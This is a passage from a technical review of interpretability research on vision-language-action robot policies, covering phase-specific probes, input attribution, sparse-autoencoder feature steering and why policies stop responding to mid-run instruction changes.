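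This makes it unlikely that the codes are peculiar to one model or simulator. But recordings allow fewer controls. The researchers couldn't move an object in a recorded episode, so they measured distance to the place where the gripper eventually closed. That distance shrinks as the grasp approaches, so "near" and "about to grasp" are almost the same thing in these data, whereas the simulator experiments had separated them.

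The phase result has a similar weakness, because the researchers labelled the phases from the gripper's position alone. A classifier that detected only whether the gripper was open, closing or closed would therefore predict the phase labels fairly well. The models also received only one frame per camera, so they could not have inferred the phase from movement between frames, as MolmoBot apparently does in simulation. The researchers did not run equivalents of the forced-contact and pause experiments on the real-robot data.

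### Other reasons for a difference between phases

Probes from two phases can disagree even if the policy's code never changes. One reason is that a quantity may vary less in one phase than in another. The variance that a probe explains is

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the quantity)

Suppose a distance probe's errors have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres throughout the episode. If the distances themselves have a standard deviation of 15 centimetres during the approach and 4 centimetres near the grasp, R² falls from 1 − 9/225 = 0.96 to 1 − 9/16 = 0.44. The probe appears to fail near the grasp, although it is equally accurate in both phases. Reporting the error in centimetres avoids this. A narrow range of distances also makes the fitted direction less reliable, because the probe has little variation to learn from, and two unreliable directions will have a low cosine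 even if the code is the same in both phases. The MolmoBot study controls for this with a repeated probe and with artificial activations that have a single code.

The scene is a more serious problem because it changes with the phase. During the reach the bowl is on the stove, and during transport it is in the gripper and may block part of the view. Two target probes may differ because one detects the arm's path and the other detects the object in the gripper. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) grouped a VLA's activations without labels and found that the groups tended to occur at particular times in an episode, more clearly in the action-generating part than in the backbone. The paper acknowledges that visual features common to those times could explain this pattern.

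A researcher has to hold the scene fixed to rule it out as an explanation, as Jiang and colleagues did when they changed only the instruction. They used six possible targets for each scene and also fitted a separate probe for scene identity. Changing only the instruction would also work later in an episode if the researcher paused the simulator during transport and kept the images and joint readings unchanged.

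Analysts choose where one phase ends and the next begins. In the MolmoBot study's simulations, the reach ended four steps before the first command to close the gripper, failed grasps and retries counted as part of the grasp, and transport began once the object had risen 3 millimetres. Other rules would also be sensible, and any boundary can mislead if the code changes gradually, as activity patterns do in the premotor cortex. Suppose a code's direction turns 10° per step, from 0° to 90° over ten steps. Averaging the first five steps and the last five separately gives two directions 50° apart, with a cosine of 0.64. This looks like two partly overlapping codes, even though the direction was different at each of the ten steps.

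The MolmoBot researchers varied their 15-centimetre cutoff from 3 to 56 centimetres, and the cosine between the two distance codes stayed below the ceiling for cutoffs up to about 30 centimetres. A full table of training and test times needs no cutoff, but the rollouts must be aligned in time. Robots reach the bowl at different steps on different runs, and King and Dehaene's simulations show that such jitter smears the table in both directions, which can make a changing code look more stable. Aligning the runs to an event such as the grasp reduces the smearing. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) organises SAE features around events in this way. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, the features that responded most strongly differed more from event to event than they did in earlier layers, so the comparison also depends on the layer.

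Finally, a probe may have learned how much time has passed. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied two tasks using a version of π0.5 with a memory of 32 frames, spread evenly over the episode and stamped with their times. In the first task, the robot had to move a cube onto a target up to five times and then press a button. In the second, it carried a cube back and forth between two targets. In the demonstrations, the step number alone correctly predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time for the first task and 80% for the second. A probe for completed repetitions could therefore score well using only elapsed time.

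The policy itself made this mistake. When Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 runs on the first task and from 44 to 10 on the second, mostly because the robot pressed the button too early. When they kept the frames from these pauses out of its memory, success returned almost to normal. Multiplying the time stamps by 1.5, without any pauses, reduced success on the first task from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press.

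Removing time stamps does not solve the problem. When Zhang and An trained a version without them, linear probes could still read elapsed time from its memory, explaining 92% and 89% of the variance on the two tasks. A better control is to insert pauses in which nothing happens. Two pauses raised the probes' count of completed repetitions by 0.94 on one task and 0.53 on the other. The count would not have changed if the probes had tracked only repetitions. The task-progress probe may also be tracking elapsed time, because progress and time rise together on any normal run.

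Another control is to compare only moments with the same step number, so that the step number can't help the probe. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to a score that is 0 throughout a failed run and rises towards 1 as a successful run nears its end. Given two moments from the same task and step, probes on π0.5 picked the one with the higher score about 92% of the time. A simpler check is to fit a probe that takes only the clock as input. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) uses this as a baseline for reading the time since a cue from a policy's memory. In Zhang and colleagues' data, progress through the run explained only 3% of the variance in the score.

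Even at the same step number, scenes can differ. At step 80, one robot may be about to finish while another has just dropped the plate, a difference visible in the images. Probes on DINOv2 and CLIP, two general-purpose vision models that never control a robot, did nearly as well as those on π0.5 across the whole data set, which suggests that much of the score comes from information visible in the images. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a video model. Its features for changes in an object's state responded strongly around the moment of change, and a fixed position in the clip explained them poorly. To distinguish a code for an event from one for elapsed time or the usual sequence of scenes, researchers have to move the event itself, as the MolmoBot study did with contact.

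## When inputs and internal features affect what the robot does

A probe can show that information is present during a phase, but only an intervention can show whether it affects what the robot does. In the easiest kind, a researcher takes the images from one moment of a recorded run, changes an input or an activation, and measures how much the predicted action changes. The robot never carries out the altered action, so this test can't show whether the change would matter for the task.

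Suppose an edit pushes the gripper 1 millimetre to the side at every step. If the policy never corrects the error, the gripper is 2 centimetres off after 20 steps and may miss the bowl. If the policy instead removes a fifth of the existing error at each step, the error e in millimetres follows

eₜ₊₁ = 0.8eₜ + 1

and levels off at 5 millimetres, which may be harmless. The test on recorded images gives the same answer in both cases, a 1-millimetre change in the action. Only a closed-loop run can tell them apart.

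An early change can also alter what the policy relies on later. The robot may be able to grasp the bowl without looking at it again after an accurate reach, but may depend on the wrist camera after a poor one. A researcher who tests the grasp only on normal runs would conclude that the camera is unimportant in that phase.

### Scoring each input in each phase

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measures how much each input contributes to success in each phase of a task. It tests OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of eight continuous actions, on 30 LIBERO tasks. The policy's inputs are a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's readings of its own position, and the instruction.

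For each task, Kim and Park took one successful run and looked for moments when the average value of some part of the action, such as the gripper command, changed sharply. They moved each boundary to the nearest query, because an input can affect the policy only when the policy reads it. This gave three to six phases per task. They call each phase-input pair a block, so a task with five phases has 20 blocks.

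To remove a block, they replaced that input throughout the phase with an average image, average position readings or an empty instruction. They then reran the whole task from the same starting state. The policy received new observations of the scene as the altered run had left it, not the recorded images.

They divided the credit for success between the blocks using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Let V(S) be the success rate when the policy receives the true inputs only for the blocks in the set S. A block's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the success rate over every order in which a researcher could restore the blocks:

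φ_b = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ V(S ∪ {b}) − V(S) ]

where N is the number of blocks and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain block b.

As a hypothetical example with two blocks, suppose a researcher replaces only the wrist camera's images, during the reach, the grasp or both:

| Phases with true wrist images | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Reach only | 90% |
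| Grasp only | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

The reach block adds 80 percentage points if the researcher restores it first and 40 if second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 60. The grasp block adds 40 points if first and nothing if second, so its value is 20. Together they account for the full gain of 80 points. Removing only the grasp block from a normal run would give that block a score of zero, even though restoring it adds 40 points when the reach has gone badly.

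Twenty blocks have over a million possible subsets, so Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders for each task, which takes 2,688 runs for 20 blocks. In artificial games small enough to solve exactly, sampling 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the input with the highest value changed at least once from one phase to the next. In the Goal suite, the instruction contributed strongly at first, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. In the Spatial suite, the wrist camera was prominent early and the position readings later. In the Object suite, the fixed camera became more important towards the end.

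The count of 25 is weaker evidence than it appears, because sampling error can change which of two inputs with similar values comes first, and each task has two to five boundaries where this could happen. Kim and Park also treated tied inputs as a joint set, and in 55 of the 92 changes they counted, the sets before and after the boundary shared an input. The rankings seem fairly robust, since they stayed similar when Kim and Park used grey, blurred or noisy images instead of average ones (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82).

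Kim and Park checked the rankings by replacing the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measuring how much success the policy lost. On a summary of these losses, the Shapley ranking scored 0.810 and a ranking based on the immediate change in the action scored 0.670, so closed-loop runs were better at identifying the information that the task depends on. A simpler method, which computed Shapley values within one phase at a time and left the other phases intact, scored 0.796. They found no clear difference between the two Shapley methods.

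Dividing the run into phases also made little difference to finding the most important input overall. Removing the input that ranked highest in the phase-by-phase analysis lowered the success rate by 0.948, while removing the one chosen without phases lowered it by 0.915. Finding the input a policy depends on most may not require phases, even if that input matters at different times.

### Success without returning to the same path

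In the two-block example, the wrist images from the grasp are redundant when the reach goes well. Kim and Park measure such dependencies by comparing the blocks' joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

I = V(both) − V(reach) − V(grasp) + V(neither)

Here I = 90 − 90 − 50 + 10 = −40 points. A negative value means each block helps more when the other is missing, and a positive value means each helps more when the other is present.

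They found 1,046 pairs of blocks from different phases with a negative value. In these pairs, the later block added 2.5 points to the success rate when the earlier block was intact and 8.2 points when it was missing. This threefold increase is less striking because they selected the pairs for showing this pattern. The effect remained in fresh runs of the strongest negative pairs, averaging −6.6 points, but it was less consistent from pair to pair than the strongest positive effects.

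Kim and Park then tested whether a later input that rescues the task also brings the arm back to its original path. Among the redundant pairs they tested for recovery, the later input helped restore success without restoring the path in 62.5% of cases, averaged over tasks. The arm also returned towards its path in half of the control pairs, which had almost no interaction, so a return to the path is weak evidence that the later input compensated for the earlier loss.

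Part of the 62.5% may reflect delays rather than new ways of doing the task, because Kim and Park compared the gripper's positions at the same step numbers. A robot that followed the original path a second late would count as having left it.

The phases also depend on step numbers, because their boundaries come from one successful run per task and stay fixed in every altered run. If losing an early input delays the grasp by 20 steps, the "grasp" block can begin while the arm is still reaching. The scores therefore apply to time windows in the reference run, which may not match what the robot is doing in the altered run. Kim and Park also tested only one policy, in simulation, so the pattern may differ in policies with a separate action expert.

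### Features that change at events

Replacing an input shows when the policy depends on it, but not which internal features carry its effect. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* looks for those features starting from events in the robot's movement.

The researchers reduced each gripper path to a few keyframes. They chose the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stayed close to the actual path at every step. The shorter tasks needed about four keyframes per run. The researchers then grouped keyframes from the same task that had similar images, robot positions and times, and kept groups that occurred in at least half of the runs. The groups covered events such as approach, contact and release. An object slipping out of a stationary gripper would not produce a keyframe, because keyframes are chosen only from the arm's movement.

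For each SAE feature, the researchers compared its activity in the five steps on either side of a keyframe with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. They subtracted each shape's average from it, so a feature with constant activity scores zero, even if that activity is high. A feature that rises from 0 to 3 when the gripper closes gets a positive score. A second ranking used each feature's average activity over the task, which would favour a feature that stays at 5 throughout the run.

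To test the rankings, the researchers set one highly ranked feature at a time to zero throughout a run. They subtracted only that feature's contribution and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE could not reconstruct. Success rates after these edits were:

| Site of the edit | No edit | Event-aligned features | Features with high average activity | Random features |
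|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, features that changed at events affected success more than features that were simply active. Ranking features by change and by activity selected sets that overlapped by only 5%. Averaging activity over the episode would have missed most of the features that affected success.

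This advantage did not carry over to π0.5. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the policy fail, so the test could not show which ranking was better. In the backbone, removing any single feature had little effect. Removing 16 random features together from the backbone's first layer reduced success on the Goal suite from 97.8% to 8.0%, but doing the same at layer 16 had almost no effect. As with the late edits to MolmoBot's gripper command, this may only mean that the layer 16 edit came too late in the network.

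The researchers removed each OpenVLA feature for the whole run, so the result doesn't show that the feature matters at the event where its activity changes. The selected features also weren't specific to one task. Suppressing a feature selected for one task reduced success by 17.8 points on that task and by 17.3 on another. The features may belong to skills that many tasks share, such as grasping.

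A feature can also influence how the robot performs a phase even when this isn't apparent from the feature's ranking or the outcome of the task. Amplifying a randomly chosen feature in π0.5's action expert by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and all 30 runs still succeeded.

### Removing a feature for part of a run

In a follow-up test, the researchers limited the edit to part of the run. They chose twelve LIBERO tasks and, for each, 15 starting states from which π0.5 normally succeeds. They then set an event-aligned feature in the last layer of the action expert to zero for different periods:

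| Period without the feature | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before the usual completion time | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps before the usual completion time | 71.1% |
| 30 earlier steps | 58.3% |
| Whole run | 16.7% |

Removing a random feature for the last 30 steps left success at 91.7%. The chosen feature therefore has some effect late in the run, and removing it earlier does more damage on average.

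The averages hide large differences between tasks. In one Spatial task, the earlier edit reduced success to zero and the later one to 46.7%. In one Goal task, success was lower after the later edit (40%) than after the earlier one (80%). For some tasks, therefore, these features do not matter most at the beginning.

Even the average difference may not be due to timing. The researchers placed the earlier window where the feature was most active, and setting a feature to zero changes the activation more when the feature is stronger, so the earlier edit was probably also larger. It also left more time both for errors to grow and for the policy to recover. A better comparison would apply changes of equal size in each phase and give the robot the same number of steps to recover.

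The result for the whole run is similarly ambiguous, because disrupting a feature could cause failure whether the feature is essential in one short phase or matters a little throughout.

### Using a feature's history to time an edit

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of one SAE feature to decide when to steer, instead of choosing a period in advance. The researchers want to make a policy succeed more often without retraining it. For each task, they collect 24 runs, including successes and failures, and select the feature whose changes over time best distinguish the two.

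Zhou and colleagues summarise a feature's history by how its activity rises and falls. Three successive values of 2, 5 and 3 have the order low, high, middle, and so do 20, 50 and 30. The method counts how often each of the six possible orders occurs, both for neighbouring values and for values two steps apart. This summary ignores the size of the activity and the step number, so they can compare runs of different lengths without aligning them.

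During a new run, the method steers only when two gates are open. The support gate opens when the feature's history is informative enough to compare with the earlier runs. The failure gate opens when that history looks more like the failed runs than the successful ones. The method then tries a range of positive and negative strengths and chooses the one it predicts will make the feature's history most like that of a successful run.

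Steering π0.5's backbone in this way raised mean success from 69.0% to 77.7% on nine two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. On three tasks with a physical robot, success rose from 31.1% to 52.2%, with 90 trials per method. Steering the action expert instead gave a mean success rate of only 70.9% on RoboTwin.

Steering the backbone helped in Zhou and colleagues' study, while removing single backbone features had little effect in the event-grounded study. These results are compatible because removing a feature only takes away its current activity, whereas steering can add much more of the feature. Zhou and colleagues' tasks also left more room for improvement than LIBERO, where π0.5 already succeeded in about 97% of runs.

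They tested the gates on eight tasks from another simulated benchmark, VLABench, with 200 runs per task:

| When the method could steer π0.5 | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Never | 23.6% |
| Only after 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| Only after 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| Without either gate | 22.4% |
| With the failure gate only | 23.1% |
| With the support gate only | 29.9% |
| With both gates | 36.1% |

Steering without gates did not help. Waiting for a fixed number of decisions before steering helped very little, so the support gate seems to do more than prevent edits at the start of a run. Tasks and individual runs apparently differ too much for one fixed delay to work well.

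These results still do not show that the best time to steer depends on the phase. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled experiment to separate behavioural phase from the robot's momentary state. A feature's history may reflect the phase, a bad grip on the object or some other problem with the run, and any of these could open the gates.

The gates also reduce the total amount of steering, so to isolate the effect of timing, a researcher could apply the same edits at shuffled times or use the schedule from one run in another. Separating the effect of phase from that of momentary state would take a further test, such as steering in closely matched situations during a first grasp and a retry after a slip.

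### Constant strength and feedback

On RoboTwin, Zhou and colleagues also kept the gates but fixed the strength of the edit. Success was 75.8% at strength 1 and 75.7% at strength 2, compared with 77.7% when the method chose the strength. Most of the improvement over the original 69.0% therefore did not require adjusting the strength. With about 1,800 runs per setting, the remaining two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

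Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues rely more heavily on feedback. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), they learn 64 directions in a policy's action-generating activations, each of which tends to move the gripper in a consistent way. A person or a vision-language model supplies a target position, such as the location of the requested object. At every query, the method predicts where the gripper will be at the end of the actions it is about to execute and adjusts the strengths α to reduce

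‖p(α) − p*‖² + λ‖α‖²

where p(α) is the predicted position, p* is the target, and the second term discourages strong edits. If the unedited policy would already bring the gripper to the target, the best strength is zero. If something knocks the arm off course, the edit at the next query can grow.

The method uses feedback about position and does not have to identify the phase. But whoever supplies the target has to know whether the robot should next go to an object to pick up or a place to put it down. The edits control only the gripper's position, and the original policy still handles grasping and release.

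On 62 difficult LIBERO tasks, this raised π0.5's success from 5.3% to 20.6%. COAST, a method that pushes activations towards those seen in successful runs, reached 6.5%, but it received no target position, so the difference may come from the extra information rather than from feedback. Two methods that received the same target but acted through the policy's starting noise reached 7.2% and 7.3%, so where a method acts seems to matter too. Gökmen and colleagues did not test their directions at a constant strength.

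In the simplest comparison, which clearly divided the task into phases, a conventional controller moved the gripper straight towards the target and handed control back to π0.5 once it was within 8 centimetres. This alone reached 16.7% on the difficult tasks. Much of the policy's trouble on those tasks seems to be in approaching the right place, after which it can often finish the task. But in scenes that tested other changes, the same controller did much worse than the unaided policy (36.6% against 58.9%), partly because it moved in a straight line and ignored obstacles.

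Unnecessary steering did harm even with feedback. Steering raised π0.5's success rate from 26.6% to 45.6% when Gökmen and colleagues swapped the positions of objects, but lowered it from 96.4% to 84.1% when they changed only the wording of the instruction. Steering toward a correct target can apparently disrupt a movement that would have succeeded anyway. A failure gate like SteerAct's might avoid some of this harm, as might a rule like that of Buurmeijer and colleagues, who edit only when a feature leaves a preset range.

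The evidence favours steering selectively over steering constantly, but it doesn't show that timing the steering by task phase works better than timing it by the robot's current situation. None of these experiments compares the same edit, at equal total strength, applied in one phase, throughout the run, and in response to feedback.

### Replaying another task inside the policy

Grant and colleagues changed much more than a few features. They recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of one task (the source) and copied them, step by step, into a run of another task (the destination). In π0.5, they replaced the activations for the whole action chunk in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The cameras still showed the destination scene.

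The override rate is the share of steps on which the robot's action was closer, by cosine similarity, to the actions from normal runs of the source task than to those from normal runs of the destination task, excluding near ties. For π0.5, the rate was 99.6% across 1,968 pairs of runs, and the robot completed the destination task in 2.6% of them. When random activations of the same size were injected in 200 runs, the rate was 45.5%, about chance level. The random activations disrupted the policy but did not make it perform the source task.

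The effect also occurred on a physical robot arm, a UR10e. When the researchers injected activations from a block-stacking run, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse injection worked in 18 of 26 trials. Without injection, the arm never performed the wrong task in 49 trials. When the researchers moved the source object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and either closed on empty air or picked up another block there.

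Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movement programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The injection results are weaker evidence for this than they appear to be. The last layer's activations contain nearly everything the action expert uses to compute its output, so replacing them with recorded ones is close to replaying the recorded actions. Replayed actions would also fail to adjust for an object that had moved.

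Results from other models fit this explanation. In SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, the override rate was 52.1%, hardly above chance. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the way SmolVLA interleaves its vision-language and action layers. But they could replace only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, so more of the original computation remained. In GR00T N1.5, the rate was 57.0% overall and ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across task suites.

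Tests without injection provide better evidence for fixed positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which OpenVLA and π0 failed on every LIBERO task after small changes in object position, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. These results suggest that the policies depend on familiar positions, but do not show where in the network that dependence arises.

The two tasks in a pair may be in different phases at the same step. For example, the source run may already be grasping while the destination run is still reaching. When Grant and colleagues aligned the runs by phase, the override rate was still 94.4%, so a mismatch in phase does not explain the effect. The original rate of 99.6% also makes it unlikely that the injection fails in any particular phase. Activations this close to the output seem to control the movement throughout the run, as one would expect if they encode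 commands rather than beliefs.

The trials with displaced objects suggest that the injected activations also determine when the robot moves from one phase to the next. After the gripper closed on nothing, the arm went on to release without searching for the object or trying again. A normal policy might notice the failed grasp from the new images, but here the recorded activations replaced any that those images would have changed.

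Researchers could test when the policy needs information about its goal by applying the same method to the backbone for only part of a run. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and injected backbone activations from runs with the correct instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% on the Goal suite, from 22% to 70% on the Object suite and from 62% to 78% on the Spatial suite. The backbone activations evidently supply much of what the missing instruction would have provided. Because the injection covered the whole run, the result does not show whether the policy needs this information only until the grasp or until the end.

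## When an instruction stops controlling the robot

Changing the instruction mid-run tests more directly when a policy depends on it. Li and colleagues did this in the kitchen with two identical bowls. The robot starts with an instruction to fetch one bowl, and at a chosen control step the researchers replace it with an instruction to fetch the other. A trial succeeds if the robot completes the new task before the old one. They call the trial captured if the robot completes the old task first, and frozen if it completes neither within the time limit.

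Li and colleagues gave the action expert the same random numbers in every run from a given starting state, so that the runs were identical up to the switch. They queried the policy every five steps, so at most four actions planned under the old instruction remained when the new one arrived.

π0 and π0.5 followed the new instruction in all 80 trials when it came at the start, in 75 when it came at step 5, in 29 at step 10 and in only 2 at step 15. At step 15 both bowls were still in place, and the gripper would not close for another 20 to 40 steps. From step 20 on, π0.5 followed none of 520 switches. Li and colleagues call this the "instruction black hole".

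A robot that fails to follow a new instruction doesn't always complete the old one. When the instruction switched from the stove bowl to the cabinet bowl between steps 12 and 42, π0 completed the old task in 78% of trials, but when it switched in the opposite direction, π0 froze in 79%. π0.5 completed the old task in 90% of trials in the first direction and 54% in the second.

Other groups have found the same weakness. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported in *SwitchVLA* that π0 handled 41% of switches made before the robot touched an object and 8% of those made during contact. Yardımcı (2026), in *Heed*, tested GR00T N1.7 on pairs of tasks that share a scene. The policy completed only the new task in 123 of 360 runs when the switch came after a tenth of the usual completion time, and in 15 when it came after a quarter.

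The decline can also be more gradual. *DeRail* (2026) tested five policies on all 90 ordered pairs of tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite. When the switch between tasks came at step 25 instead of step 10, success fell from 90% to 34% for π0.5 and from 94% to 59% for LingBot-VA, a world-action model. The researchers discarded all leftover actions and cleared any memory at the switch, so neither can explain the failures. The results fit Kim and Park's finding that the instruction contributes strongly at first in this suite.

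### How much of the new instruction reaches the arm

Success rates show only the outcome of a switch. To measure the immediate effect of the new words on the planned movement, Li and colleagues define a transmission ratio:

ρ = (Δ · d) / ‖d‖²

Here d is the change in movement that the new task requires. It equals the average movement in successful runs of the new task from similar states, minus the average movement that the policy plans under the old instruction. Δ is the change that the new instruction produces. The researchers measure it by giving the policy the same images with each instruction. A ratio of 1 means the policy makes the full change, and 0 means it makes none.

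Suppose the new task requires a change of d = (4, 0), or 4 centimetres to the right. If the new words change the planned movement by (1, 2), the ratio is (1 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 0.25. A change of (0, 3) gives a ratio of 0, because the words change the movement, but not towards the new target.

Li and colleagues measured the ratio along runs without a switch. The table sets it beside the number of switches that each policy followed:

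| Step | Switches followed by π0 | Switches followed by π0.5 | Ratio for π0 | Ratio for π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 20 | At most 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

As the ratio fell, the action-generating part of each policy kept giving the instruction between 0.92 and 1.20 times as much attention as at the start. Anyone who used attention to judge whether the instruction still mattered would therefore have been wrong.

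The two policies differ after step 10. The ratio for π0 stays between 0.36 and 0.49 through the approach and the grasp, although the policy follows almost no switches then. At a ratio of 0.41, the average planned movement is still closer to the old one than to the new one, which may help explain why π0 freezes more often than π0.5. For π0.5, the ratio recovers to 0.13 at step 30 and 0.45 at step 60. By step 60 the gripper has usually closed on the old bowl, and π0.5 followed none of the 80 switches that came after the grasp. The words therefore affect the planned movement again, but the recovery doesn't show that they control which bowl ends up on the plate.

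*DeRail* located a similar loss inside π0.5. It compared step 10 of a run in which the robot was approaching a wine bottle with step 25, when the gripper was close to the bottle. At each step, it gave the policy four different instructions with the same images and random numbers, and measured how far apart the resulting activations were. The separation at step 25 was still 95% of its step 10 value in the backbone, at the words for the object, but only 19% at the end of the action expert's computation. The detailed comparison covers only a few states, but it agrees with Li and colleagues' result that the loss occurs after the network has processed the words.

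Increasing attention to the new instruction should then do little. Li and colleagues found that it raised π0.5's success rate from 1.2% to at most 5% when the instruction switched between steps 12 and 42. Exaggerating the difference between the two instructions while the policy generated its actions raised the rate to 11.2%, with nearly all the successes coming from switches at step 12.

*DeRail* had more success with a similar idea. Its method asks the policy for actions under the new instruction and under the instruction for a competing task, and then computes

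a = a_new + w(a_new − a_other)

where w sets the strength of the correction. In a CALVIN scene (another simulated benchmark) with three coloured blocks and a button, this raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% for switches about halfway to the first object. The new words must still have had a small effect in a useful direction in many of those states, or there would have been nothing to amplify.

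### Why ordinary training allows it

Each demonstration in an ordinary training set has one instruction from start to finish. Li and colleagues prove that training on such data cannot penalise a policy for ignoring the instruction once the situation reveals the task.

Let χ be the execution state, which is everything the policy receives apart from the instruction, such as images and joint positions. The training loss is the average error over the demonstrations:

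J(π) = E[ℓ(π(χ, l), A)]

where l is the instruction, A is the demonstrated action and ℓ measures the error. The committed region is the set of states that occur with only one instruction in the demonstrations. Call that instruction g(χ). The starting state of the two-bowl task lies outside the region, because it occurs with both instructions. A state in which the arm is approaching the stove lies inside it, because only "stove" occurs there.

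Now take any policy π and build a second policy that ignores the instruction throughout the committed region:

π̃(χ, l) = π(χ, g(χ)) if χ is in the committed region, and π(χ, l) otherwise

On every demonstrated example in the committed region, l equals g(χ), so the two policies produce the same action. They also agree everywhere outside that region, so J(π̃) = J(π). They can differ only on combinations absent from the demonstrations, such as an arm near the stove with the word "cabinet". In these cases, the second policy moves exactly as it would under "stove", so its transmission ratio is zero.

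Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change this argument. But equal loss doesn't determine which of the two policies training will produce. Li and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks tend to rely on the simplest sufficient cue. A network could instead keep using the instruction in later states as it does at the start of the run, and π0's ratio of about 0.4 suggests that π0 partly does this. The proof also assumes a sharp boundary around the committed region, which real data don't have.

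Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, reached a similar diagnosis earlier. They measured how much the instruction tells us about the policy's action in a given state s:

I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L)

where H is the uncertainty about the action. If the policy behaves in the same way under every instruction, knowing the instruction L doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the result is zero. Across several policies and training sets, this quantity had a correlation of 0.74 with success after a switch. Unlike the transmission ratio, it doesn't distinguish a change towards the new target from a change in some other direction.

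If Li and colleagues' explanation is right, the instruction should stop controlling the robot at about the time the execution state begins to reveal the task. At step 10, the probe that received no instruction identified the bowl almost perfectly, and success after a switch in instruction had fallen to half its initial level or less. In the Goal suite, where the probe had to choose among ten tasks, it reached 69% accuracy for π0 and 84% for π0.5 at step 20. By then, π0 followed only 2 of 48 switches to a different object, and π0.5 followed only 12 of 48.

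The agreement in timing is good but not conclusive evidence. Many things change as the arm leaves its starting position, and the policy may not use the information the probe decodes. The match is also weaker in the Goal suite, where π0 follows fewer switches than π0.5 even though π0's probe is less accurate.

### The object is settled before the destination

By the same argument, different parts of one instruction should stop controlling the robot at different times. For example, demonstrations of putting a bowl on the stove and putting the same bowl on a plate begin with the same reach and grasp, so the state doesn't reveal the destination until the bowl starts to move towards the stove or the plate. A policy that ignored the destination before then would make errors on its training data. The state reveals earlier whether the object to pick up is a bowl or a wine bottle, as soon as the arm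 heads for one of them.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in the Goal suite:

| Step of the switch | π0.5, new object | π0.5, same bowl to a new destination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 40 | 7 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 60 | 1 of 48 | 14 of 16 |

π0 followed every change of destination up to step 60. π0.5 stopped following such changes at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl towards the old destination.

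Results on a physical robot were similar. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on ordinary demonstrations of four kitchen tasks and changed the instruction during a run. Before a grasp, the policy followed 0%, 20% and 40% of the changes in three pairs of tasks. When the robot was carrying a bowl to a shelf and was told to put it in the sink instead, it succeeded in 80% of trials. All these figures are multiples of 20%, so the samples were probably very small.

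A single commitment time for "the goal" would therefore be misleading. At step 40 of a run, the instruction may no longer determine which object the robot fetches but still determine where the object goes. Researchers would then reach opposite conclusions about whether the policy still uses its instruction, depending on whether they swapped only the object or only the destination.

### Training on changed instructions

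If the problem lies in the data, adding demonstrations in which the instruction changes partway through should reduce it. In these examples, the arm is near the stove when the instruction contains the word "cabinet", so a policy that ignores the new word makes errors. If such examples make up a tenth of the training set and ignoring the word produces an error of 1 on each, ignoring it raises the average loss by 0.1.

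Li and colleagues produced 596 training episodes for the two-bowl scene without human demonstrators. In 477 of them, the instruction changed during the run. A scripted controller then moved the arm above the new bowl, and π0.5 finished the task. After ordinary imitation training on these episodes, π0.5 followed 87.5% of the switches between steps 12 and 42, compared with 1.2% before. π0, trained on similar data, followed 62.5%.

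The training and test runs used different starting states but the same two tasks, so the result doesn't show that the policy would respond to changes between other tasks. The comparison with the original policy also doesn't separate the effect of the switches from that of extra training. Chen and colleagues make a better comparison because their baseline also had extra training, on ordinary demonstrations. Adding generated switches helped where this baseline had mostly failed to respond. In the three pairs tested before a grasp, success rose from between 0% and 40% to between 80% and 100%. When the destination changed during transport, success stayed at 80%.

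Training may also explain part of the difference between the robot and monkeys. The monkeys in Ames and colleagues' study could redirect a reach after a late target jump, but they had practice, since such jumps occurred on a fifth of their trials.

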